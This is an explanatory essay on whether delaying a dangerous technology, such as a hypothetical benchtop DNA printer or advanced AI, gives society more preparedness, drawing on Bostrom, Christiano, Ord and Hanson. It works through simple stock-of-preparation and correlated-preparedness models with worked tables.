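# Whether delaying a risky technology improves later preparedness for its risks

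## The question and the terms it needs

People who want to slow down a technology that could cause great harm usually argue that a later arrival would leave society more time to prepare. Others doubt that anyone would use the time. Suppose a cheap benchtop machine that prints DNA accurately enough for its owner to assemble a dangerous virus could arrive in 10 years or in 20, depending on what governments and firms do now. Suppose also that no country is ready for it today: nobody checks what such machines print, new vaccines take too long to make, and no law covers the owners. The two sides disagree about what would be done in the extra 10 years.

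One answer is that a society would be better prepared for a technology that arrived later. Vaccine research, screening software, treaties and the training of inspectors all take years, and much of what a society builds in the first decade is still there in the second. The argument assumes only that people add safeguards faster than the old ones decay, so that even slow work adds up to more in 20 years than in 10. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

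The sceptic argues that delay may leave the causes of unpreparedness in place. If politicians look no further than the next election, safety work earns nobody a profit and rival states distrust each other, ten more years will pass under the same conditions. If governments act on a danger only once it is visibly close, a ten-year delay also postpones the start of their preparations by just as long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) made two points in *Existential Risks* that support the sceptic, though he was arguing for something else. He wrote that reducing the risk of human extinction is a global public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they pay, so markets may supply too little of it. He also noted that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it. On the sceptic's view, a society that would be unprepared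 in year 10 would probably be unprepared in year 20 too. A model of correlated preparedness can quantify this claim.

Neither of Bostrom's points fully establishes the sceptic's view that waiting is useless. The public-goods argument shows that preparation will be too slow, but preparation still accumulates even if markets undersupply it every year. The arms race is a single case, and the failure to prevent it is little evidence of how much worse an earlier arms race would have been.

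### Dates, preparations and two kinds of risk

The *arrival date* is the date when a technology first becomes able to cause the harm in question. For the DNA printer, this is the first day somebody could use it to make the virus, which may be well after it is invented or first sold. *Preparedness* means the technical safeguards, rules, institutions and trained people that are in place on the arrival date and lower the chance or size of the harm. A vaccine that finishes its trials a year after the arrival date doesn't add to preparedness in this sense, however useful it becomes later.

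A *delay* is any postponement of the arrival date, whether deliberate or caused by something like a recession or a failed experiment. A *pause* is a deliberate, temporary halt to work on the technology, and the delay it causes can differ in length from the pause itself. If one country's laboratories stop for three years while all others continue, the delay may be a few months.

Whether waiting is dangerous in itself depends on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines a *state risk* as one that comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent there. Asteroids are the standard example. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. If the probability of disaster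 in any one year is a constant h, the probability of at least one disaster in n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. At h = 0.5%, this is about 4.9% over 10 years and 9.5% over 20.

A *step risk*, also called a transition risk, is the risk of moving from one condition to another. People face it once, when they make the move, and its size does not in general depend on how long the move takes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) illustrates both kinds of risk with a patient who has advanced heart disease and is deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of dying each day, which accumulates over time. Surgery carries a much larger risk on a single day, but if it goes well, the patient then has years of better health.

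A state risk is therefore a reason to leave the condition soon, other things being equal, while a step risk by itself is no reason to hurry or to wait. Postponing an operation from January to June does not make it safer unless the hospital finds a more skilful surgeon in the meantime, which is one of the things Bostrom's patient has to consider. In the case of the DNA printer, better preparedness corresponds to the better surgeon. The sceptic claims that if preparedness did not improve this year, for reasons that have not gone away, it probably will not improve next year either.

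Some technologies are dangerous both when they arrive and afterwards. The invention of nuclear weapons was a step, but it left a standing danger that has risen and fallen with relations between the states that own them. The DNA printer would probably be similar. The months around its arrival might be especially dangerous, and every year afterwards would bring some chance of misuse. Preparedness at the arrival date matters for both periods, because a society that has screening and vaccines in place when the machine arrives also has them in the years that follow.

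### Reasons for wanting a technology later

"Later would be safer" can mean several things. Michael Aird separated the possible reasons in *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, a post he described as a quickly written reframing of existing ideas.

*Ordering* is the wish for a technology to arrive after particular developments that make it less dangerous. For example, someone might want reliable screening of DNA orders to exist before cheap DNA printers do. Aird observed that a person who cares only about ordering might be indifferent between the technology arriving in 5 years and in 50, if the safeguard were equally likely to come first in both cases. Such a person prefers a later date only because it usually makes the safeguard more likely to come first.

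People who want *gradualness* want the technology to arrive in many small steps instead of a few large ones. Small steps give more people the chance to notice that something dangerous is coming. They also give researchers more time when they can see roughly what the technology will look like and who will control it, and can aim their work accordingly. For example, biologists might want to watch small releases of a gene drive, which spreads a chosen gene through a wild population, for a good while before anyone attempts a large one. The arrival date is a doubtful proxy for gradualness too, because a technology that arrives late can still arrive suddenly.

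*Distance from now* is the difference that remains between an earlier and a later date when the order and pace of events are the same at both. The main reason to think it helps is that people are already working on safeguards, or will be by default, so each extra year adds more of their work. This work covers norms and government as well as technology, and nobody has to know beforehand which efforts will matter. Aird called the resulting protection less targeted but also less brittle than a better ordering of specific events. Human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit, is a plausible example. Several prominent scientists have asked for a long public discussion before anyone uses it, without being able to say exactly what the discussion should produce.

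Only this last reason depends on time itself. Suppose every invention arrived ten years later, in the same order and in steps of the same size. A person who cares about ordering or gradualness would gain nothing, while one who cares about distance would gain ten more years for preparatory work. The sceptic's objection is therefore strongest against this reason, because the extra years help only if somebody does that work. If effort is close to zero and stays there, a longer period adds very little.

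A footnote in Aird's post adds that the world might become safer for reasons unrelated to any effort to reduce the risk. For example, states that want profitable trade might build habits of cooperation that also make a dangerous technology easier to manage. A delay could then help even if nobody prepared for the technology. The sceptic who points to lasting obstacles has not ruled this out, but anyone who relies on it has to show that the trend is towards safety, and relations between states have worsened over some decades and improved over others.

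### Differential technological development

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom used the term *differential technological development* for a policy of slowing technologies that raise risk and speeding up those that lower it, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be completely effective, but that people could affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they appear. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons for as long as possible. EA Forum's *Differential progress* adds that Bostrom proposed this as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole, and that his later work broadened "technology" to include institutions and ideas. In *Differential Technology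 Development*, Sandberg gave vaccines as a historical example. There was little reason they had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

This differs from plain delay. Suppose that the DNA printer is 10 years away and a good screening system is 14 years away, which leaves four unprotected years. Delaying only the printer by five years would close the gap, and so would finishing the screening system five years sooner. But a long recession that delays both by five years would still leave four unprotected years. A general slowdown can therefore postpone the printer's arrival without improving preparedness when it arrives, even if nobody is short-sighted or idle.

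One weakness of the policy is that people disagree about which technologies to hasten and which to delay. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, cited a national missile shield. It looks defensive, yet many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme thought a shield would make the United States more willing to strike first. Another example comes from Bostrom's own 2002 paper, which listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. This objection is most serious for plans that depend on long-range forecasts, and much less serious for a case like DNA screening, where the safeguard exists to deal with one known machine. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive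 innovation*, pointed to low-emission energy as a case where managing the timing of technologies can already reduce harm.

### Preparedness, total risk and cost

Arguments about delay often confuse three questions: whether a delay raises preparedness, whether it lowers the total risk, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. The sceptic disputes that delay raises preparedness. Even if it does, the delay may still be a bad idea.

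Waiting can improve preparedness and still raise total risk. Let h be the state risk in each year of waiting and r the step risk at the arrival date, which falls as preparedness rises. The chance of getting through both safely, for an arrival after n years, is (1 − h)ⁿ × (1 − r). In an invented example, ten more years of preparation cut r from 20% to 15%. If h is 0.5%, the total risk falls slightly, from about 23.9% for an arrival in year 10 to 23.1% for one in year 20. If h is 1%, it rises from about 27.6% to 30.5%. Preparedness improves equally in both cases, but in the second the added state risk outweighs the reduction in step risk. The break-even point is a state risk of about 0.6% a year, and it would be lower if some of the dangers grew during the wait.

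So the argument over preparedness matters most when the step risk is large and the yearly state risk of waiting is small. Bostrom thought in 2014 that this was the situation with advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of discussion notes on his book, this was a large part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. In this situation, a modest gain in preparedness is enough to justify waiting on safety grounds. When the state risk is high, the gain has to be large and come quickly.

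Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on what people forgo while they wait, which can be a lot. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which he thinks superintelligence could prevent. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and assumes they have 40 years left on average without the technology and 1,400 with it. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x is below about 97%. Someone who also counts future generations, or who doubts the 1,400 years, will get a very different threshold.

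When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, he assumes that safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe over time, which the sceptic doubts. Even so, most of the optimal delays in his model last less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a brief wait removes most of the danger, and very slow progress usually does too because waiting achieves so little. But if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch. So even if the sceptic is right about preparedness, that alone does not show that the technology should come early.

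## How waiting time turns into preparation

One way to work out how much a delay adds to preparedness is to treat preparedness as a stock, like a grain store that people add to every year while some of the old grain spoils. If the technology arrives in year T, the stock at arrival is

S(T) = Σ pₜ × eₜ × (1 − d)^(T − t), adding up the years t = 1, 2, …, T.

Here eₜ is the effort people put in during year t, and pₜ is the productivity of that effort, or how much preparedness one person adds in a year of work. The term d is the share of the stock lost each year as trained staff leave and plans go out of date. The last factor is therefore the share of year t's work that still exists at the arrival date.

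Suppose 50 people are preparing for the DNA printer and each adds 0.2 units of preparedness a year, on an arbitrary scale, for a total of 10 units a year. The table shows the stock of preparedness if the printer arrives in year 10 or year 20, under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Stock in year 10 | Stock in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady effort, no decay | 100 | 200 |
| Steady effort, 10% decay a year | 65 | 88 |
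| Steady effort, 20% decay a year | 45 | 49 |
| Productivity falls 10% a year, no decay | 65 | 88 |
| Productivity falls 10% a year, 10% decay a year | 39 | 27 |
| Effort grows 10% a year, no decay | 159 | 573 |

With steady effort and no decay, doubling the time doubles the stock. If 10% of the stock disappears every year, it can't grow past 100 units, because at that size it loses 10 units a year, which is all that the 50 people can replace. The second decade adds about 23 units, compared with 65 in the first. At 20% decay, the limit is 50 units, and the second decade adds fewer than 5.

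Diminishing returns have a similar effect, because people tend to do the easy things first. If each year's work adds 10% less than the previous year's, the totals are the same as with 10% decay. But with diminishing returns, people could stop working and keep what they had built, whereas with decay they have to keep working just to stay level.

When both happen at once, the stock peaks at about 39 units around year 10 and then shrinks, so a ten-year delay leaves society worse prepared. This combination is probably too pessimistic for most safeguards, because rebuilding a lapsed screening programme from its old manuals is usually easier than inventing one. But it shows that preparedness can fall during a delay even if nobody stops working.

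A larger stock of preparation also doesn't always make the technology safer when it arrives. Suppose screening works only once nearly every manufacturer has installed it, which takes 80 units. Increasing the stock from 65 to 88 units would then make screening work, but increasing it from 45 to 49 would have no effect.

The reasoning so far applies when a delay changes only the number of years available to prepare. In practice, whatever postpones the technology may also slow the preparation, and how hard people work and how useful their work is may depend on how close the technology is.

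### When everything slows together

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *On progress and prosperity* (2014) that the overall speed of progress matters less than people think. He was replying to people who expect faster progress to keep making society better at coping with problems, as it has in the past. Christiano agreed that progress was very good for people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. But he thought that humans create almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs, and that most of the danger came from technologies still to be developed. Faster progress would therefore bring the dangers forward at almost the same rate as the means of dealing with them. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have improved the lives of people in the nineteenth century, but the same events would then have followed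 a hundred years early. In his view, how fast people solve problems relative to how fast they create them matters more.

A general slowdown, like the recession that delays both the DNA printer and its screening system, therefore adds nothing to the stock. With decay, it reduces the stock, because staff still retire and vaccines still expire at the usual rate. If all work runs at half speed, the 50 people add 5 units a year instead of 10, and the printer arrives in year 20 instead of year 10. At 10% decay a year, the slower society has about 44 units when the printer arrives, compared with 65 for the faster one.

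Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are an exception, since their timing does not depend on human technology. A reader of Christiano's essay argued that a society that develops faster will be better able to survive them, and added contact with aliens to the list. Someone replied that the combined chance of such events is less than 0.01% a year. The reader answered that even 0.01% a year adds up to about 10% over a thousand years. That may matter when comparing centuries of fast and slow growth, but the risk over a ten-year delay is about 0.1%, too small to affect most decisions about a dangerous technology.

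In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that whether advancing progress is good depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. People know very little about whether it does. He suggests either studying the connection or trying to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others.

It may be hard to slow a technology more than the preparation for it when both depend on the same things. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an example from AI. Some people want to improve the abilities that safety researchers most need from AI systems, such as careful conceptual reasoning. But a lack of these abilities may also hold back AI development, so improving them could speed up both safety research and AI development, leaving less time for safety plans that need time more than better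 tools. Withholding such improvements could slow both.

### Work that takes a fixed time

A general slowdown can still help if some of the preparation takes a fixed number of years however rich the society is. In 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this idea to argue that slower economic growth would probably make advanced AI safer. He thought safety research needed a long series of mathematical insights, each depending on the one before, so hiring more researchers would not speed it up much. He thought developers of unsafe AI could more easily divide their work among many teams and would gain more from cheap computing power, so slower growth would delay them more than it delayed safety researchers. He wrote that he would rather unsafe AI were due in 2055 than in 2035.

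Suppose that building a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of work that people can do in parallel, while the safety theory takes five steps of three years each, which must be done in sequence. A rich economy pays 100 builders and has the AI in year 10, when the theorists are still on their fourth step. An economy half as rich pays 50 builders and has it in year 20, five years after the theorists have finished. The smaller budget doubles the time needed to build the AI, but each step of the theory still takes three years.

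Several people who replied to Yudkowsky doubted that safety work was unusually hard to divide among researchers. One pointed to peer review and similar institutions, which had let mathematicians explore new areas quickly by working in parallel. Another thought that time limited chip research more than safety research, because chip research already had as much money as it could use. If so, extra economic growth would do more for safety than for computing power.

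Another objection was that the argument had too many separate claims. One critic gave each claim at most an even chance of being true, and all of them together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could make an event look improbable by listing supposed requirements for it and leaving out the other ways it might happen. A moon landing would have looked impossible by this method. This is a fair reply to the calculation, but it is not evidence that safety research has to proceed in sequence. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* later made a similar complaint about another writer with the same view, saying that he had not really presented any evidence for it.

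A separate reply accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth would have the opposite effect. If the economy grows while the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with better tools and fewer chores can complete a sequence of work that several people would otherwise have divided between them, without handing over to a beginner halfway through. On this view, even a small convenience such as a better coffee lid gives researchers a little more time to think. In the example above, if growth cut each step from three years to 18 months, the theory would be ready after seven and a half years, before the AI arrived.

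Much therefore depends on which steps growth can shorten. Better software speeds up calculations and proof checking, but not a vaccine trial that has to follow volunteers for two years, and it may do little to speed up a treaty that several parliaments have to debate. According to the reply to Yudkowsky, growth might speed up everything except thinking and preparing, but that is a separate argument and not an obviously correct one.

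How early such work needs to start is also uncertain. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. He thought this was a reason to do some research early, because adding many more people at the last minute would bring diminishing returns. But he was less certain of this effect than of any other he discussed, and the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. If those examples are typical, the need to do work in sequence is a good reason to avoid a last-minute rush but a weak reason to delay a technology by decades.

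### Early work and late work

The value of a year's work can depend on when people do it. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and how to deal with it. Ord calls this *nearsightedness*, and it is his main reason for waiting. He imagines a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may discover afterwards that AI was not the greatest danger, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work without her. If so, she would have achieved more by starting later, when she knew what was needed.

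Three kinds of work are more valuable when done early. *Course-setting* means finding out whether people are working on the right problem, and changing direction if they aren't. *Self-improvement* means gaining lasting abilities, such as an education, political influence or a better-run organisation, which are more useful the longer people have them. *Growth* increases the amount of work people can do later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought recruitment could do much better than this, and that an early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

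Ord considered it quite plausible that research on a specific danger is worth less than a tenth as much if done now rather than later, and that work on growth or course-setting is worth ten times as much if done now. These are rough judgements. He made them when surveyed experts' median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, more than 25 years away. Someone who expects a danger within five years has less reason to spend time recruiting. Even when the danger is distant, Ord would keep some specific research going, because it can show whether the danger is real and attract other researchers to the problem.

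Unglamorous early work can therefore make the later years of a delay much more productive. In the last row of the table, people use their early years to expand the field by 10% a year, so the second decade adds 413 units, more than two and a half times as many as the first. A field may gain very little from the extra decade if it does not grow and its members spend the time guessing at the details of a machine nobody has designed yet.

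The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful about early work. In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people should usually wait for problems to appear in a substantial form before trying to deal with them, because by then they will know more and, if they save their resources, have more to spend. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the task of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought that even setting up a field of study would have been absurd then, because people need a field only shortly before they use it. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson added that detailed knowledge of how a system works has usually been the key to controlling it.

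Hanson makes an exception for dangers that arrive suddenly. If an AI could go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful in one jump, people could only act before the jump, and they would not know when it was coming. Even if the average wait were two centuries, with the same probability every year, there would be a 0.5% chance of a jump next year, which he agrees is high enough to justify doing something. But he thinks such a jump is unlikely, since most innovation consists of many small improvements. Locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards.

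A weakness of waiting is that people have to know roughly how long they can wait. Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in early 2023 that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031 in around a year, though he suspected they had overreacted. Someone who planned to start work ten years before the expected date would have aimed for 2033 under the old forecast, but should have started in 2021 under the new one.

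Christiano also thinks late work is much more valuable, but he doesn't conclude that early work is pointless. Commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he wrote that most AI safety work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, although the average difference was smaller. Safety researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and society invests more in safety as the risk becomes more immediate.

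Christiano used this to argue that rapid early progress does less harm than it seems to. Suppose an advance makes AI systems a year better but brings dangerous AI only half a year closer, because investment, computing power and the training of new researchers still take time. Safety researchers lose a year now but get half a year back later. They break even if the later time is worth twice as much, and gain the equivalent of four present years if it is worth ten times as much. Even so, Christiano thought that faster progress had probably been harmful since about the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, though he said he might well decide in retrospect that this was wrong.

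Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez argued that because extra time is more valuable late in AI's development, more AI safety researchers should work on slowing AI down. They compared two ways of gaining a year. In one, a safety test reveals dangerous behaviour in an AI that a company is about to release, and the leading companies stop development. In the other, companies publish less of their research, which slows progress throughout. Both give researchers another year for work that has to be done in sequence, at a point when there are more of them and they understand the problem better. But only the late stop lets them study nearly finished systems and use powerful AI assistants. These advantages could plausibly make a year of research five to ten times as valuable as a year at the time of writing.

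Alexander was less convinced that later time is worth so much more. The safety researchers he had spoken to were already fully occupied with existing systems. They could probably do better work on more advanced systems, though not overwhelmingly better, and they would have preferred time to understand the ones they had. One of them thought the argument for faster progress had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

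AI assistants could make early human work more valuable. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) compares two possibilities. If human and AI research add up, and AI systems will soon do most of it, then what people do now matters little. For example, when people contribute 10 units and AI systems 100, doubling the human part raises the total only from 110 to 120. But the output of the AI systems might depend on how well people can direct and judge them. If output is human knowledge multiplied by AI labour, doubling the knowledge doubles the total. Early human research could then make the later AI work useful, even if it looks insignificant by comparison.

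### Preparation that starts when the danger is close

Effort can depend on the approach of the technology as well. In *proximity-driven preparation*, people begin only when the technology is visibly close. Hanson recommends something like this for most problems, while the sceptic about delay fears that governments will do it whether or not it is wise. Let w be the number of years between the start of preparation and the arrival date. If effort and productivity are constant and nothing decays, the formula for the stock becomes

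S = p × e × w.

The stock of preparation no longer depends on the arrival date T. Suppose a working prototype of the DNA printer alarms governments three years before the first dangerous machine arrives. Nobody prepares before the prototype appears, and afterwards people add 10 units of preparation a year. If the machine arrives in year 10, preparation starts in year 7 and the stock reaches 30 units. If difficulties in the basic chemistry postpone everything by ten years, the prototype appears in year 17 and the machine arrives in year 20, so the stock is again 30 units.

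Suppose the prototype still appears in year 7, but a licensing rule keeps the first dangerous machine from arriving until year 13. People then have six years to prepare instead of three, and the stock of preparation doubles to 60 units. If the stock decays by 10% a year, the extra time raises it from about 27 to 47 units. In this example, a three-year delay after the warning adds more preparation than a ten-year delay before it.

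Societies usually do some preparation before a prototype appears. If a few researchers add 1 unit a year until then, the stock is 37 units when the technology arrives in year 10. The ten-year delay before the prototype raises it to 47, and the three-year delay after the prototype raises it to 67. Early delay helps more as this background effort grows, but in this example researchers would have to add 3 units a year before the prototype for the ten-year delay to add as much as the three-year one.

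The effect of a delay also depends on what prompts people to start preparing. If a prototype or an accident prompts them, a delay after that event gives them more time to prepare. If they instead start three years before the expected arrival date, a delay known in advance may only postpone the start. An unexpected delay helps more because people have already started, provided they keep preparing after they learn of it.

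Alexander describes a hopeful version of this in AI. A system might do something frightening, perhaps kill a few people with a drone, and provoke a serious international response. It would be better for this to happen five years before a far more dangerous system arrives than five months before. But he also doubts that there is always a single, easily noticed point when a danger becomes real. He imagines an oil company that promises to act once climate change becomes a threat, then keeps waiting for final proof that never comes. If governments behave the same way, w could shrink to zero however slowly the technology develops.

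A society that starts preparing late can still be ready in time. If three years are enough to install screening and train inspectors, a society that begins three years before the DNA printer arrives will be ready whether the printer comes in year 10 or year 20. If the work takes five years, it will be unready in either case. So when preparation depends only on how close the technology is, and the lead time w stays the same, a society that would be unprepared at the earlier date would also be unprepared at the later one.

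## A model of correlated preparedness

Scepticism about delay doesn't depend on a fixed lead time. If the causes of unpreparedness are likely to last, an extra decade helps less than it seems to. A simple model can show how much less, and under what conditions the decade would barely help.

A brief search found no published model of this argument, so the model below is an illustration based on reliability theory, the engineering study of how often things fail and how often they fail together. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on EA Forum, contains the closest informal argument. It treats the years before GPT-3 as a kind of pause, when AI safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and so worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. The post describes the results as poor and predicts that a deliberate pause would go badly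 too. But the obstacle in those years was a shortage of things to study, which has since eased. If a pause began today, researchers could keep studying today's systems, though not better ones.

The opposing view, that extra time lowers the risk, is easier to find in print. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, applied it to superintelligent AI. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) has a formal version, in which a harmful technology becomes harmless at some rate as people find legal or technical fixes. The rate may be lower once the technology is widely used, because its harms are then harder to deal with. If the rate were a known constant of about 3.6% a year, the chance of a fix would be 30% in any decade, and ten years without one would not lower the chance for the next ten. The sceptic disagrees with that last step, because ten years without a fix suggest that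 something is wrong and may stay wrong.

### Four types of society

Nobody knows how good the world will be at preparing for the DNA printer. We can represent this uncertainty with 100 possible societies, each consistent with everything people know today. Some would be prepared whether the printer arrived in year 10 or year 20, and some would be prepared at neither date. Others would be prepared only in year 20, perhaps because they finished their screening system in year 14. A few might be prepared only in year 10, because they set up a screening system in year 8 and closed it in year 15 to save money.

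The table shows two invented ways of dividing the 100 societies among these types.

| Type of society | No correlation | Strong correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared at both dates | 15 | 30 |
| Prepared only at the later date | 35 | 20 |
| Prepared only at the earlier date | 15 | 0 |
| Prepared at neither date | 35 | 50 |

Let p₁ be the probability of being prepared in year 10 and p₂ the probability of being prepared in year 20. Societies that are prepared at both dates count towards p₁ and p₂ equally, so they cancel out when we subtract one from the other. The gain from delay is therefore

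p₂ − p₁ = P(only late) − P(only early).

In both columns, p₁ is 30% and p₂ is 50%, so the delay adds 20 percentage points. In the first column, half of the societies are prepared in year 20, whether or not they were prepared in year 10. In the second, every society that is prepared in year 10 stays prepared, but only 20 of the other 70 become prepared by year 20. The correlation between preparedness at the two dates is 0 in the first column and about 0.65 in the second, even though the gain from delay is the same.

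So correlation alone doesn't show that delay is useless. If we know p₁ and p₂, we already know the gain from delay. Correlation matters when someone knows only p₁ and has to estimate p₂. A supporter of delay might reason that if the world has a 30% chance of being prepared after ten years, another ten years must offer another 30% chance. The probability of being unprepared would then fall from 70% to 49%, and p₂ would be 51%. This treats the second decade as an independent chance. A sceptic can reply that the same obstacles may persist through both decades, so a world that is still unprepared after the first may have less than a 30% chance of becoming prepared in the second.

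### The catch-up probability

We can quantify this reply with a model that divides time into ten-year periods. Each possible society has a fixed chance x of becoming prepared during any period that it begins unprepared. This chance varies across societies because of shared causes, such as short political horizons. Once a society is prepared, it stays prepared. Let m be the average of x across all possible societies.

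The correlation r between success in one period and success in the next equals the variance of x divided by m(1 − m), the largest variance x could have. If every society has the same chance of success, r is 0 and the outcome in the second period is independent of the first. If some societies are certain to succeed and the others are certain to fail, r is 1 and each society has the same outcome in both periods.

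Adding a second period helps the societies that fail in the first and succeed in the second. For a society with chance x, the probability of this is (1 − x)x, or x − x². The average of x is m, and the average of x² is m² plus the variance. The gain from one extra period is therefore

m − m² − r × m(1 − m) = (1 − m) × m(1 − r).

A share 1 − m of the societies failed in the first period. Dividing the gain by that share gives the probability that a society which failed the first time succeeds the second time:

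catch-up probability = m(1 − r).

It is as if a share r of the societies had to repeat their first result while the rest got a fresh chance of m. The table shows the case where m is 0.3.

| Correlation r | Catch-up probability | Gain from one extra period | Prepared after two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 21 points | 51% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 10.5 points | 40.5% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 2.1 points | 32.1% |

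A correlation of 0.5 still leaves half the gain from delay. The gain nearly disappears only when r is close to 1, so a sceptic who thinks delay barely helps has to show that shared causes almost entirely determine whether a society prepares, and that luck and events within each period matter very little.

If m is low, a delay may add little preparedness even without any correlation. If the average chance of preparing is only 5% per period and the periods are independent, an extra period adds less than 5 percentage points to the overall chance. Someone who thinks the world is bad at preparing may have a low m in mind, which has a different remedy from a high r. Better funding could raise m in every society, whereas a high r means that a few kinds of society do nearly all the preparing.

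The catch-up formula also fails if the correlation comes from practice. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that pausing AI development once would make it much easier to pause again, partly because the machinery for pausing would already exist and people would no longer think it impossible. Preparing for dangerous technologies might work the same way. If every society has a 30% chance of meeting its first challenge, and success raises its chance of meeting the next one to 65% while failure leaves it at 30%, the correlation between the two results is about 0.33. The formula would then put the catch-up probability at about 20%, but it is actually 30%, because failing the first challenge doesn't lower a society's chance of meeting the next. A historian who finds that the same countries repeatedly prepare well therefore has to find out why before using the formula.

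### Why each further period adds less

In the model, a long delay is also worth less per decade than a short one. Suppose 50 of the 100 possible societies face an obstacle they can never overcome, while each of the other 50 has a 60% chance of becoming prepared in any period. The average chance is again 30%. In the first period, 30 of the capable societies succeed, leaving 70 unprepared, of which only 20 are capable. In the second, 12 of those 20 succeed, so the catch-up probability is 12 out of 70, or 17%. In the third, about 5 of the 58 still unprepared succeed, or 8%. The probability falls, even though no society has become worse at preparing, because capable societies leave the unprepared group and those that remain are increasingly the ones that rarely or never prepare.

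Statisticians who study survival call hidden differences of this kind *frailty*. Among patients who look alike, the frailest tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even though nobody's health has improved. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a similar pattern in debugging. Programmers usually find and remove the faults that cause the most failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves the program less. In a database of problems with large IBM systems, a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only about once every 5,000 years.

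In a more gradual version of the model, x can take any value between 0 and 1 and follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities in that range. When m is 0.3 and r is 0.5, the average chance among societies that have already failed n times is 0.3/(1 + n), which falls from 30% to 15%, 10% and 7.5% as n goes from 0 to 3. The next table gives the share of societies that are prepared after each period.

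| Correlation r | One period | Two periods | Three periods | Four periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 51% | 65.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 40.5% | 46.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 32.1% | 33.2% | 33.9% |

At r = 0.5, the first extra period adds 10.5 points and the second about 6, compared with 21 and 14.7 if the periods were independent. Someone who assumed independence would expect the world to be prepared about three times out of four after three extra decades, but at r = 0.5 the chance is about one in two.

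For delays of more than one period, m and r do not determine the gain. In the example with 50 blocked societies, r is about 0.43, and the second extra period adds 4.8 points. A beta distribution with the same m and r gives the same 12-point gain for the first extra period but 7 points for the second. The second gains differ because the beta distribution has many societies with a very low chance of preparing but none with a chance of exactly zero. This distinction matters a great deal over a long wait.

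### How engineers treat failures that happen together

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail once in 10,000 attempts. But they may share a design fault, a careless maintenance crew or an overheated room. The *beta-factor model* assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both. If β is 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 1% from the shared cause plus (0.9%)² from independent failures, or about 11 in 10,000. Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause.

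The correlation r works much like β, but for two periods instead of two pumps. The cases differ only in how often failures occur. Pumps rarely fail, so almost any shared cause accounts for most of the risk of losing both, whereas failing to prepare may be common. With m at 0.3, 49% of societies would fail to prepare in two successive periods even if the periods were independent.

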